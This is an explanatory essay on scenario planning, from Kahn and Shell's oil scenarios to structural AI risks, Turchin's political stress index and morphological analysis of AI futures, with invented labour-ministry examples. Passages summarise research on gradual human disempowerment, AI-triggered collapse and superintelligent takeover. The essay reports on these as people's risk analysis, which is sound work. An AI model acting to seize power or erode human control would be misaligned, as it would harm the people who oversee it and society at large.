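# Scenario planning for advanced AI and structural social change

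## What is scenario planning, and how does it differ from forecasting?

In scenario planning, an organisation prepares for the future by developing several different accounts of how events could unfold and testing its plans against all of them. Military analysts in the United States developed the method in the 1950s, the oil company Royal Dutch Shell made it famous in the 1970s, and companies and governments use it today. A forecast states what someone expects to happen, or how probable it is, whereas a scenario is a plausible, internally coherent account of how the future could unfold and why, with no claim that it is likely. Planners usually work with a scenario set, a small group of contrasting scenarios meant to be used together. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) also describes this as ordinary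 practice.

People in the field use "scenario" more loosely than this. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) found more than two dozen definitions of the term in *The current state of scenario development*. Some cover only an end state, such as a day in the life of 2040, while others require the chain of events that leads there. Planners need that chain because the end state alone doesn't show them where to intervene.

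The future could go in more ways than anyone can list, so a planner who works with three or four scenarios leaves out nearly all the possibilities. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the planner chose the scenarios and on what was wrong with using a single forecast.

### Why a sound estimate can mislead

In this example with invented figures, a labour ministry has to decide how many retraining places to fund for people who lose their jobs to AI over the next five years. Its economists expect 100,000 people to need a place if employers adopt AI slowly and 900,000 if they adopt it quickly. They think the two cases are equally likely, so their best estimate is the average, 500,000, although neither case produces that number. An empty place wastes €5,000, and a person left without one costs the state €20,000 in benefits and lost tax. If the ministry funds 500,000 places, it faces an even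 chance of 400,000 empty places (€2 billion) or 400,000 people without one (€8 billion), an expected loss of €5 billion. If it funds 900,000, the expected loss falls to €2 billion, because everyone gets a place in both cases and the ministry loses money only if adoption is slow, when 800,000 empty places waste €4 billion.

The argument so far only supports publishing the spread along with the average, which a competent forecaster would do anyway. Scenarios become worth the effort when the ministry has no defensible way to set the odds, and an even split between "slow" and "fast" would be little more than a guess. Its economists may disagree about whether AI mostly replaces workers or mostly makes them more productive, and its ministers about whether a worse-paid job is an acceptable outcome for a displaced worker. Under such deep uncertainty, people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right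 model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes.

The futures may also differ in kind, which no single number can show. In a scenario the ministry might call Closed Doors, employers keep their staff but stop hiring beginners, because AI does the work juniors used to learn from. Redundancies stay steady while youth unemployment rises, so retraining places for dismissed workers help almost nobody. In Empty Offices, a few large service companies cut whole departments within two years, and the towns around them lose their main employer. In Slow Mixing, liability rules and wary customers slow adoption, and the ministry is left with a costly programme that has no users. Closed Doors and Empty Offices could reduce employment by the same amount but require quite different spending.

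Pierre Wack, the economist who directed Shell's scenario work from 1971 to 1981, made the best-known case against relying on forecasts. In *Scenarios* (1985), he argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are usually about right. Forecasters tend to assume that tomorrow will resemble today. This assumption mostly holds, so managers come to trust the forecasts, which then fail just when a whole strategy is about to become obsolete. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts put American growth for 1982 at 2.1%, but the economy shrank by 1.8%. Giving a range doesn't always prevent such failures. Wack reproduced a major oil company's 1978 projection of world oil demand, and by 1984 actual demand was far outside the projected range. Wack was promoting a rival method and chose examples of failure, but the record behind his argument, compiled by Stephen McNees of the Federal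 Reserve Bank of Boston, also includes forecasters' successes. They did quite well for more than half of the period after 1970, and their four large errors came when growth or inflation changed course sharply.

Wack's alternative started by separating predetermined elements of the future from critical uncertainties. Predetermined elements are the consequences still to come from events that have already happened. When heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, people downstream can know that a flood is coming and roughly which day it will reach each city. For the ministry, the age structure of the workforce is predetermined in this way, since nearly everyone who will be working in ten years is already alive. A critical uncertainty is a factor that matters greatly for the outcome and whose future state is unknown, such as whether new kinds of work will appear in the places where old ones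 vanish. Wack had little patience with scenarios that merely put numbers on an obvious uncertainty, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel. The ministry's version would be "high, medium and low job loss", and officials would learn nothing about causes from it.

### Herman Kahn and the origin of the method

Scenarios came out of planning for nuclear war. In the 1950s Herman Kahn was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the American military. Fosbrook's *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (2017) traces his interest in stories to a doubt about RAND's computers. In a 1957 survey of analytical techniques, Kahn and Irwin Mann separated "statistical" uncertainty, which comes from random fluctuation and can be calculated, from "real" uncertainty, which arises because people start from different assumptions and want different things. Their example was the value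 people put on different categories of human life, civilian or military, friendly or enemy. The later idea of deep uncertainty is close to "real" uncertainty.

Kahn responded by writing out hypothetical sequences of events. Each scenario had to show, step by step, how a situation might come about and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. The screenwriter Leo Rosten suggested the name, a Hollywood term, according to the journalist Art Kleiner in strategy+business' *The man who saw the future* (2003). In 1961 Kahn left RAND and co-founded the Hudson Institute, which sold the approach to government agencies and then to companies, including Shell.

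Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel were developing a similar practice in France at the same time as Kahn, according to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history by two former Shell insiders. The American school came to attach probabilities to outcomes, while the French school concentrated on what ought to happen. Shell's planners knew both and chose a third standard, plausibility. Their approach spread widely. Wilkinson and Kupers cite an American government report that traced 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed to the Shell process.

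### Shell before the oil shock

In 1965 Shell introduced a computerised planning system that covered the next six years and assumed existing trends would continue. Oil projects last far longer than that, so Shell also assigned a planner, Ted Newland, to study the long term. In 1967 Newland and Wack took part in a scenario exercise under Kahn at the Hudson Institute. Meanwhile, Wack, then at Shell's French subsidiary, had tried the method on a small problem with two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market. The four resulting combinations disappointed everyone, because each implied its own obvious strategy and the four strategies conflicted.

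By Wack's account, the first scenarios for headquarters, in 1971, were tidy, consistent and quantified, but top management could do nothing with them either. The team therefore went back to studying the actors, asking how much oil each producing country had and how much revenue it could usefully spend. Saudi Arabia had vast reserves and expected more income than it could absorb, while Indonesia needed the money but lacked the oil. A country in Saudi Arabia's position had good reason to leave oil in the ground, so the endless growth in supply that Shell was counting on made no sense from the producers' point of view.

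In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios in two families. In the A family, a supply disruption arrived in 1975, when a price agreement came up for renegotiation. In the B family, enough energy somehow appeared. The B scenarios were meant to show managers what they would have to believe to carry on as before. One of them, which became known as the "three miracles", required huge discoveries in every oil region at once, producers willing to run down their reserves for the consumers' benefit, and no war or accident in a system without spare capacity. Shell's own exploration staff gave each region about a 30% chance of finding enough. If there were four such regions and their results were independent, the chance of finding enough in all of them would be 0.3⁴, or under 1%.

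By 1973 Shell's planners had dropped the B family and regarded a steep price rise as predetermined, so they varied its timing and the response of governments. They also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. This weakens the case for citing Shell as proof that scenarios beat forecasts, because its celebrated scenarios were built around a good forecast, which the planners reached by studying incentives instead of extending trends.

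The Arab oil embargo followed in October 1973, and prices roughly quadrupled. Some accounts of how Shell's scenarios helped the company afterwards claim more than the archives support. The company's anniversary account, Shell (2013), presents the planners as people who keep Shell from being surprised by events, and Kleiner credits the energy-crisis scenarios with helping Shell prosper more than its rivals, while admitting that the company ignored many later warnings. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, uses Wack's papers and British government records to confirm that the planners described a crisis beforehand and warned governments. But the planners expected it around 1975, and other oil companies were issuing warnings too.

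The scenarios' influence inside Shell is harder to establish. Wack conceded that after the 1972 presentations no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on them, and that the embargo itself converted the remaining doubters. Fosbrook questions whether the scenarios led directly to better strategy or profits, and reports that former insiders call Shell's foresight an urban legend. Turnbull replies that Wack's papers do show an effect on the company. Accounts also differ on the dates of the scenarios called "the Rapids". Wack places them in 1973, the historian Jenny Andersson says work on them started in 1971, and Kleiner says Wack coined the phrase in 1975. It is safest to conclude that Shell's planners understood the oil market unusually well and persuaded some of their colleagues in time. One company's experience of one crisis cannot settle whether the method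 helps in general, and the wider evidence is mixed.

Shell's practice shows this reduction. Wack later judged six scenarios far too many and regretted that the 1972 set had no proper names to convey what drove each one. In a November 1985 sequel, he recalled hearing a futurist present six scenarios and finding them "impenetrable". Wilkinson and Kupers record that Shell went from six or seven scenarios to three by the mid-1970s, then discovered that managers given three tend to take the middle one as the best guess, which turns the exercise back into a single forecast. From 1989 the norm was two, which people could remember and use, but which covered far fewer of the possible futures.

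### What could happen and what should happen

Shell's planners meant their scenarios to be exploratory, which means they describe what could happen, whether or not anyone wants it. Normative scenarios start from a goal and describe how to reach it. Bishop and colleagues take this distinction from a typology by Börjeson and others, which also includes a predictive type for accounts of what will happen, called forecasts here. Closed Doors and Empty Offices are exploratory. To write a normative scenario, the ministry could start with "in ten years' time, nobody who loses a job to AI is out of work for longer than six months". It would then work backwards to the laws, budgets and training colleges that must exist five years earlier, and from there to what it must start now. Planners call this backcasting.

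A ministry needs both exploratory scenarios and scenarios of the future it hopes for, and it has to keep them separate. If officials test a policy only against the future they hope for, they don't learn how it would perform in others. If they only explore, they may never say what they are trying to protect. Shell's planners generally avoided pairing a good future with a bad one because, as Wilkinson and Kupers explain, managers learn nothing from an ideal future and would rather not think about a catastrophic one.

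In practice, scenario planning can blur the line between exploring possible futures and promoting one. Andersson (2021) read Shell's scenario archive for *Ghost in a Shell* and found that the company's 1967 exercise already contrasted a harmonious world of free trade, the "Belle Epoque", with a "world of internal contradictions" full of protectionism and state control, in which the oil majors declined and died. Andersson concludes that Shell used scenarios partly to influence governments and the public in favour of a future led by multinationals. Such scenarios can still be plausible, but whoever chooses the contrast also suggests which future a sensible reader should prefer, as a ministry would if it titled its scenarios "Innovation" and "Stagnation".

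### Two routes to a scenario set

Planners can develop a handful of scenarios by starting with either stories or numbers. In the story-first approach, which Shell used, they interview people, argue about driving forces, draft a few narratives and only then add numbers. Wack's colleague Napier Collyns recalled that Wack "regarded computer modeling as the enemy of thought", yet the team quantified its scenarios in volumes, prices and effects on each producer and consumer. Planners use the numbers to check the stories. If the ministry's Empty Offices scenario has two million people leaving office work while income tax receipts keep rising, they must explain how or change the story.

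The simulation-first route starts with calculation and adds the narrative afterwards. A simulation is a computer model that works out, step by step, what follows from a set of assumptions. Each execution with one set of input values is a run, and a large collection of runs with different values is an ensemble. Suppose the ministry's model has five uncertain inputs, including the speed of adoption, the rate at which new jobs appear and the generosity of benefits. If the analysts try every combination of six values for each input, they get an ensemble of 6⁵, or 7,776, runs. They mark the runs in which unemployment passes 12%, look for the input values those runs share, and write a story about how such a combination could arise. The two routes can also be combined. *Oil scenarios for long-term business planning* (Jefferson and Voudouris, 2011) links Shell's kind of oil scenario to agent-based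 simulation, in which many simulated individuals or firms each follow their own rules.

Each method can miss possible futures. Story-writers can use facts that nobody has put into a model, as Wack's team did when it gave weight to Japanese anxiety about being cut off from imports. But they are limited to what the people in the room can imagine, and they discard most possible futures without examining them. A simulation can find a dangerous combination that no expert proposed, but only among the factors its builders included. If the ministry's model has no separate category for first-time jobseekers, Closed Doors will not appear in any of the 7,776 runs. Simulation-first analysts keep a record of the futures they discard, which story-writers do not, so they can count how many of the high-unemployment runs fall outside their named scenarios.

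## What are structural risks from AI, and what is social stability?

Structural risks from AI arise from how AI changes incentives, power and institutions, and from how these shape AI in return, rather than from a single accident or misuse. In the ministry's scenario Closed Doors, employers stop hiring beginners. Each employer's decision is reasonable, but together these decisions leave young people without a way into work, even though no AI system malfunctions and nobody uses one to do harm.

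Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, proposed this perspective because analysts were sorting AI's dangers into only accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. In misuse, someone applies AI unethically, for instance by faking a video of a politician. Their main structural example is nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power has little reason to strike first if its rival can strike back. If AI made hidden submarines and missiles much easier to track, a government might fear losing its weapons in a first strike and escalate early in a crisis, which could lead to war even if every AI system worked as designed.

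The three cases differ in how much depends on one person's behaviour. A more careful engineer might have prevented the crash, and without the forger there would be no video. But a calmer defence minister would have the same reason for fear as the nervous one, so the risk of war would hardly change. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

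Existing pressures also affect how people build and use AI. After a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in 2018, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an overly sensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The crash was an accident with structural causes, so accident risks and structural risks overlap. One could reserve the term "structural risk" for risks in which structural causes matter most, but according to *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, that category would have vague boundaries. Vague boundaries are less of a problem for planners than for people who compile lists of risks, because planners mainly need to know which causes they could change.

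### Kilian's three categories and one loop

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, turned this perspective into a framework, and the journal *AI & Society* published a version in 2026. Kilian, who had worked on a survey of AI experts in 2022, divides structural risks by what comes first:

- **Prior structural causes.** Social conditions make AI more dangerous. Companies racing each other may release a model before anyone has tested it thoroughly.
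- **Causes in the AI systems.** The technology comes first and changes society. Kilian's main example is the algorithms that choose what people see on social media and may push them towards more extreme views. Kilian describes their influence on the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American election as widely believed, which is weaker than proven.
- **Harmful feedback loops.** Each side's reaction gives the other a reason to react more strongly. China's merging of civilian and military research increased American distrust, and the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips. China then sped up its own chip production, which gave Washington further reason to worry.

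Kilian concedes that this sorting is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", because an analyst who starts the same story one step earlier may put it in a different category. The framework's three drivers (trust, power and incentives) are more useful than the sorting. Kilian traces them from individuals and companies up to states and the world. A change in one driver can set off changes in the others.

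The ministry's problem includes a loop that is easier to follow. The figures are again invented and start from the fast case, in which 900,000 people lose their jobs.

1. Each of them used to pay €10,000 a year in tax, so the treasury loses €9 billion a year just as more people claim benefits.
2. Parliament cannot agree on a tax on AI profits, and the government cuts benefits and retraining instead.
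3. People who have lost their jobs, and others who expect to be next, conclude that the state will not help them.
4. Many of them vote for parties that promise to punish somebody, whether AI companies, immigrants or the government. Parliament splits further, and a compromise on taxing AI profits becomes less likely.
5. As trust falls, more people and firms hide their income. Revenue drops again, and the government is back at step 2 with less money.

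The fifth step turns the chain of events into a loop. It relies on a point from political science, cited in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), that states collect taxes largely because most people comply willingly. The fourth step is harder to predict, because people who lose their work may turn to radical parties or give up on politics. *What is Work For?* (2026) cites research on both, including a study of radical-right voting among the "losers of automation" and another of political participation among unemployed young people in Geneva.

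The best place to break the loop is probably step 2, while the problem is still mostly financial. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) supports this view. Its flowchart runs from capable AI through widespread use and job loss to people who cannot afford basic necessities. No single actor causes the harm, so much of the protection has to come late in the chain, from managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's needs.

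### Two accounts of slow harm

Kulveit and colleagues think that humans could lose control of the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system seizes power. These systems serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems need human work. The second reason is easy to overlook because these systems have always needed human work. Workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of American GDP for over a century, and workers do most of the buying. If AI did the work instead, income would no longer go mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what workers want.

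AI could also make governments less dependent on their citizens. Governments funded mainly by oil revenue rely less on their citizens' taxes, so they have less reason to listen to them. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies could be in a similar position. Governments also depend on police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders, whereas AI systems that replaced them might not.

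In this account the state has plenty of money, whereas in the ministry's loop it runs out. Job losses could leave a state too poor to keep its citizens' trust or rich enough to do without it, so planners cannot tell which danger to prepare for from an unemployment forecast alone. Sharing out the wealth from AI is the obvious remedy for the first danger, but it could worsen the second. People could pay their bills, but they would rely for their income on a state that no longer needs them.

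Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford even necessities. Relative disempowerment might look like success, with economic growth, less crime and efficient public services.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025) describes an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Most writing about AI catastrophe instead concerns a "decisive" event, such as a superintelligent system taking over.

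Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. Surveillance is routine, and fake videos have left people unsure what to believe. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments cannot coordinate a response because they are busy with domestic problems and few people trust them. Without the earlier problems, society might have withstood the same attack.

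One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how quickly a shock can spread, but most economies recovered, so it gives little support to the claim that a collapse would be permanent.

### Would people let it happen?

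The philosopher Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh both leave out how people would respond. In Jedlička's view, their accounts describe only positive feedback, in which each change reinforces the next, and no negative feedback that would slow the process down. People mostly watch in these accounts, but historically they have often organised. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters won contract rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union might cushion job losses with its stronger social protection, while the Chinese government could control both the technology and what people say about it.

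Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people's expectations of advanced AI could cause, possibly before such AI exists. The mechanism resembles a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. If enough people believe that AI is about to take over, they may force governments to stop its development and so prevent the takeover they expected.

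Both earlier papers anticipate part of this criticism. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but argue that the pressures in one system undermine resistance in the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grow. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and mentions a threshold beyond which negative feedback can no longer contain the damage. Jedlička therefore goes too far in claiming that they consider only reinforcing feedback. The more important problem is that neither paper works out when resistance would succeed.

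The historical evidence is also inconclusive, since Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Successful resistance might not keep a society stable either. A revolt that stopped companies from replacing workers could preserve people's influence and still cause years of violence.

For planners, the criticism is mainly that a single named story omits other possible outcomes. A ministry that worked only with "gradual disempowerment" and Kasirzadeh's 2040 collapse would have no scenario in which an anti-AI movement wins an election, or in which one country copes while its neighbour doesn't. Jedlička suggests many places where the path could branch but does not give a systematic procedure for turning them into scenarios.

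### How to measure social stability

Social stability is the ability of a society's institutions to absorb shocks without widespread violence, breakdown or loss of legitimacy. A stable society can still change. For example, its institutions absorb a shock when angry voters replace the government and the losers leave office peacefully.

Stability also differs from freedom and human control, since a population in relative disempowerment might be very calm. A planner who cares about freedom and control as well as stability needs separate measures for them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several for human influence, including AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

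The simplest way to measure instability is to count demonstrations, riots and deaths, but by then the trouble has started. Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, tries to measure the pressure beforehand. Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, adapts an index that the sociologist Jack Goldstone proposed in 1991. Goldstone had compared revolutions to earthquakes, in which pressure builds slowly and a sudden trigger releases it. Turchin's political stress index, Ψ, is the product of three components:

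**Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD**

| Component | Formula | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Mass mobilisation potential (MMP) | (1/w) × (N_urb/N) × A | w: workers' wages relative to GDP per person; N_urb/N: share of the population living in cities; A: share aged 20 to 29 |
| Elite mobilisation potential (EMP) | (1/ε) × E/(sN) | ε: average elite income relative to GDP per person; E: number of elites; sN: number of government jobs |
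| State fiscal distress (SFD) | (Y/G) × D | Y: state debt; G: GDP; D: public distrust of state institutions |

The second component reflects Turchin's idea of elite overproduction, when more people hold or seek elite positions than society can accommodate. Some of those who miss out may lead a discontented public.

Because Turchin multiplies the components, moderate changes can add up to a large one. Suppose that in a hypothetical country, relative wages fall by 10%, the number of elites per government job rises by 20%, debt grows from 60% to 75% of GDP, and distrust rises from 50% to 60%. If everything else stays the same, the index doubles (1/0.9 × 1.2 × 1.25 × 1.2 = 2), although no input changed by more than a quarter. A low value in one component can also offset high values in the others, so a solvent and trusted state can have a low index even if its workers are poor. Turchin assumed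 that the components multiply and did not derive this from data.

The index's one well-known success is Turchin's 2010 prediction that the next decade would bring growing instability to the United States and Western Europe. *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2020) checked this prediction against an international archive of political events and found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had increased. The prediction got the direction right, but Turchin was assessing his own work, and other theories could also explain a rise in protest.

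*Squeezed from the top*, a study of Chile, compares the index with recorded unrest from 1938 to 2019. Unrest peaked around the 1973 coup, in the early and mid-1980s, and from the early 2010s onwards. The researchers used the same record to estimate each component's weight, so a good match shows that the index can describe Chile's past, but not that it could have predicted the unrest.

Few independent studies have tested the theory behind the index. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical history, counts 35 works based mainly on the theory, only two of which set out to test it. One is Turchin and Korotayev's own check. The other, Georgescu's *The structural-demographic theory revisited* (2023), compares the theory with American data and is unfavourable. Turchin attributes falling relative wages largely to an oversupply of workers, but in the estimates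 Georgescu uses, automation accounts for 63% of the variation in wages between 1980 and 2016, and labour supply for only about 11%. Elite incomes also kept rising, although the theory implied that they would eventually fall. Georgescu concludes that elite overproduction did not predict political instability in recent decades, and that growing inequality drove the rise in the index.

Georgescu's criticism is a serious problem for the theory as an account of modern societies, though Georgescu accepts that the theory has support for pre-industrial ones. The criticism also makes the wage component more relevant to AI, because if automation was already the main influence on relative wages, further automation could raise the index even without a surplus of workers.

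The review lists applications ranging from the late Roman Empire to Chile in 2019, but none to AI. *Using AI to model future societal instability* connects Turchin's work with AI, but it discusses AI as a tool for modelling unrest rather than as a cause of it. A planner could still work out where AI's effects would enter the formula. Lower relative wages would raise the first component, and lost tax revenue would raise debt in the third. If the government automated half of its own jobs, the second component would double. But the formula counts only government jobs, so the closed law firms and banks in Closed Doors would affect the result only if they reduced elite incomes.

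Kilian proposes an index that starts from the technology instead. It would score how fast AI spreads, how deeply companies and armed forces build it into their work, how well policy keeps up, and how dependent people and organisations become. Kilian suggests data sources but does not calculate scores. Because this index concerns the pressure that AI creates, it could complement the other index, which concerns the strain a society is already under.

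### Why one trend is a poor guide

Feedback makes it hard to judge early on how large a problem will become. In the ministry's loop, the first loss of tax revenue is €9 billion a year. If every lost euro leads to another 50 cents of losses through cuts and distrust, the total eventually reaches 9/(1 − 0.5), or €18 billion. At 90 cents it reaches €90 billion, and above one euro it keeps growing until something stops it. The first year's accounts look the same in every case. Small errors in estimating this figure also matter more as it approaches one euro. Raising it from 50 to 55 cents increases the total from €18 billion to €20 billion, while raising it from 90 to 95 cents increases the total from €90 billion to €180 billion.

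Delays make it hard to see the connection between cause and effect. Benefit cuts might take a year to reach people, who might then wait three more years for an election. Unemployment could be falling by then, and an analyst comparing the two trends would see politics getting harsher as the job market improved. Some delays are much longer. Turchin notes that a burst of population growth produces an unusually large group of young adults 20 to 25 years later.

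Small differences in people's thresholds for joining in can make two nearly identical societies behave quite differently. Jedlička cites the sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose 1978 model of riots starts with 100 people in a square. One will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. The first person throws a stone and all 100 end up rioting. If the second person needs to see two rioters instead of one, nobody joins the first, even though a survey of average anger would hardly distinguish the two crowds.

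Turchin, Gavrilets and Goldstone write in *Linking “Micro” to “Macro” Models of State Breakdown* that forecasters struggle to tell when an apparently stable state has become dangerously unstable, and whether protests that have already started will grow into a revolution or die out. Knowing that unemployment is rising is not enough to judge either. Forecasters also need information about debt, trust, the strength of opposition groups and how people react to one another. Planners therefore need to consider these factors together, but even a few of them can combine in far more ways than anyone could write up as scenarios.

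## How do experts choose a few scenarios from millions of combinations?

Planners who rely on expert judgement usually narrow the combinations in one of two ways. In a workshop, they can pick the two most important uncertainties and write a story for each of the four ways these could turn out. Or they can use general morphological analysis, listing every combination of the factors they care about and removing those whose parts contradict each other. The workshop is easier to run and explain, while morphological analysis covers more factors and records which combinations the experts rejected.

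### Four stories from two uncertainties

Planners call the workshop method intuitive logics. It grew out of Shell's practice, and Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, describe it as a group process that explores the limits of what could happen without attaching probabilities. Published versions have anywhere from five steps to fifteen or more, but the usual procedure comes down to four:

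1. The group lists the driving forces, which are political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal developments largely outside the organisation's control.
2. It ranks them by importance and uncertainty. FoAM, a network of arts and research labs, suggests scoring uncertainty from 1 to 10.
3. It takes the two forces that rank highest on both counts, chooses two opposite outcomes for each, and crosses them to make a grid of four boxes. A British government worksheet allows 45 to 60 minutes for developing these axes.
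4. It splits into smaller groups to write the stories. In slides on the method, Wright asks for the key events, their order and the reasons behind them.

The labour ministry's group might score its driving forces like this (the scores are invented):

| Driving force | Importance | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Whether new work appears where old jobs vanish | 9 | 9 |
| How fast employers adopt AI | 9 | 8 |
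| Public trust in the state | 8 | 8 |
| Revenue from taxing AI profits | 8 | 7 |
| Liability rules for AI | 5 | 7 |
| Age structure of the workforce | 8 | 1 |

The age structure is important but predetermined, so it goes into all four stories. The top two forces become the axes, and Empty Offices fits the box with fast adoption and little new work. Closed Doors also fits that box, but the group can keep only one of them.

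Trust fell one point short of a place on the grid, even though the ministry's loop of falling revenue and benefit cuts depends on it. The writers can still mention trust, but they will probably give it one value in each story without asking what would happen if it were different. If each of the five uncertain forces has two possible outcomes, there are 2⁵, or 32, combinations. Each of the grid's four boxes contains eight of these combinations, and the group writes a story for only one of the eight.

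Bishop and colleagues think it is almost impossible to capture the uncertainties of the future in two dimensions, but that the 2×2 grid still strikes the right balance between sophistication and ease of use for a professional audience. Roth et al. (2024) address the complaint that such grids are simplistic by design and propose a version that works with any number of factors. Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014) contrast two interpretations of the standard grid in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, showing that planners disagree on how to use it.

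### Setting out every combination

General morphological analysis goes back to the astronomer Fritz Zwicky. Its users begin with a list of descriptors, which are factors that can each take one of a few defined states. For a small example, the ministry could choose four:

| Descriptor | Possible states |
|---|---|
| Adoption of AI | slow; fast |
| Effect on jobs | few losses; beginners shut out; whole departments closed |
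| Revenue from taxing AI profits | small; large |
| Support for people without work | cut; maintained |

Multiplying the numbers of states gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. The group then carries out a consistency check. It compares each state with every state of the other descriptors, which makes 30 pairs, and asks whether the two could exist together. Suppose it rejects two pairs:

- Slow adoption cannot go with whole departments closed. Four combinations contain this pair.
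- Slow adoption cannot go with large revenue, because there would be few AI profits to tax. Six combinations contain this pair.

Two combinations contain both pairs, so the group removes 4 + 6 − 2 = 8 and keeps 16.

In an example this small, the group could have inspected the 24 combinations faster than the 30 pairs. Checking pairs becomes the faster method in larger problems, because each new descriptor multiplies the number of combinations but only adds to the number of pairs. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) gives the example of nine descriptors with four states each, which form 262,144 combinations but only 576 pairs.

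Ritchey distinguishes three reasons for rejecting a pair. Some pairs are logically contradictory. In a Swedish model of bomb-shelter policy, building shelters "only in the largest cities" contradicted giving everyone the same quality of shelter. Others conflict with what people know about the world, such as a plan to reduce earthquake risk by preventing earthquakes. People reject others because they find them unacceptable. Swedish fire chiefs rejected giving specialised equipment to crews who weren't trained to use it, although this was possible. Rejecting pairs for this last reason is risky in exploratory work. If the ministry rejected every combination with benefit cuts because it disapproved of the cuts, it would exclude some of the futures it most needs to prepare for.

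The check can also remove too many scenarios, so Ritchey advises groups to reject a pair of states only when the two conflict directly. For example, someone at the ministry might argue that slow adoption rules out benefit cuts because it means few job losses and so little pressure on the budget. That argument depends on the effect on jobs, which has its own descriptor. Rejecting the pair would also delete the scenario in which adoption is slow, beginners still can't find work and parliament cuts their support.

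Checking pairs can also remove too little, because some conflicts involve three states. Suppose the law forbids the government to borrow. If whole departments closed, the government could support the unemployed with large revenue from AI profits, or it could cut support. If few people lost their jobs, it could maintain support with small revenue. Any two of closed departments, small revenue and maintained support can therefore occur together, but all three cannot. One of the 16 remaining combinations contains all three. The ministry could catch it by merging revenue and support into a single descriptor with four states, which turns the three-way conflict into a pair. But somebody has to notice the problem first, which is much harder with thousands of combinations than with 16.

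Ritchey estimates in *General Morphological Analysis* (2022) that a check typically removes 90% or even 99% of the combinations. According to Ritchey's earlier paper, far more combinations often remain in models of the distant future because experts can rule out little with confidence. Either way, planners must choose a few combinations that contrast usefully and describe the events that lead to each one.

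### Fifteen million AI futures

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, applied a variation of this method to advanced AI, using 14 descriptors. Six concern the technology, including how capable it becomes, how fast it advances and how widely it spreads. Three cover competition and the main risks, and five cover control, such as who develops advanced AI first and how strong international governance is. For competition, the possibilities include cooperation, national isolation, monopoly by large companies and an arms race.

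The paper gives the total number of states as 47, but its appendix defines 46, with four states for each of four descriptors and three for each of the other ten. The published number of combinations also implies 46, since 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544. Even a check that removed 99% of these combinations would leave more than 150,000, so Kilian and colleagues needed another way to narrow them to a handful.

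Researchers asked people to rate every state for its likelihood and its impact on society and security. They received 79 surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact, which many respondents found harder to judge. The respondents came from universities, AI companies, risk research and AI safety forums. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the highest impact rating, 0.88, to a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from human level to superintelligence within days or less, but rated its likelihood at only 0.45. An arms race scored high on both, with 0.86 for impact and 0.67 for likelihood.

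These likelihood ratings are not probabilities. The ratings were 0.42 for advanced AI arriving within 20 years, 0.66 for 20 to 40 years and 0.43 for later. They add up to 1.51, although only one of the three can happen.

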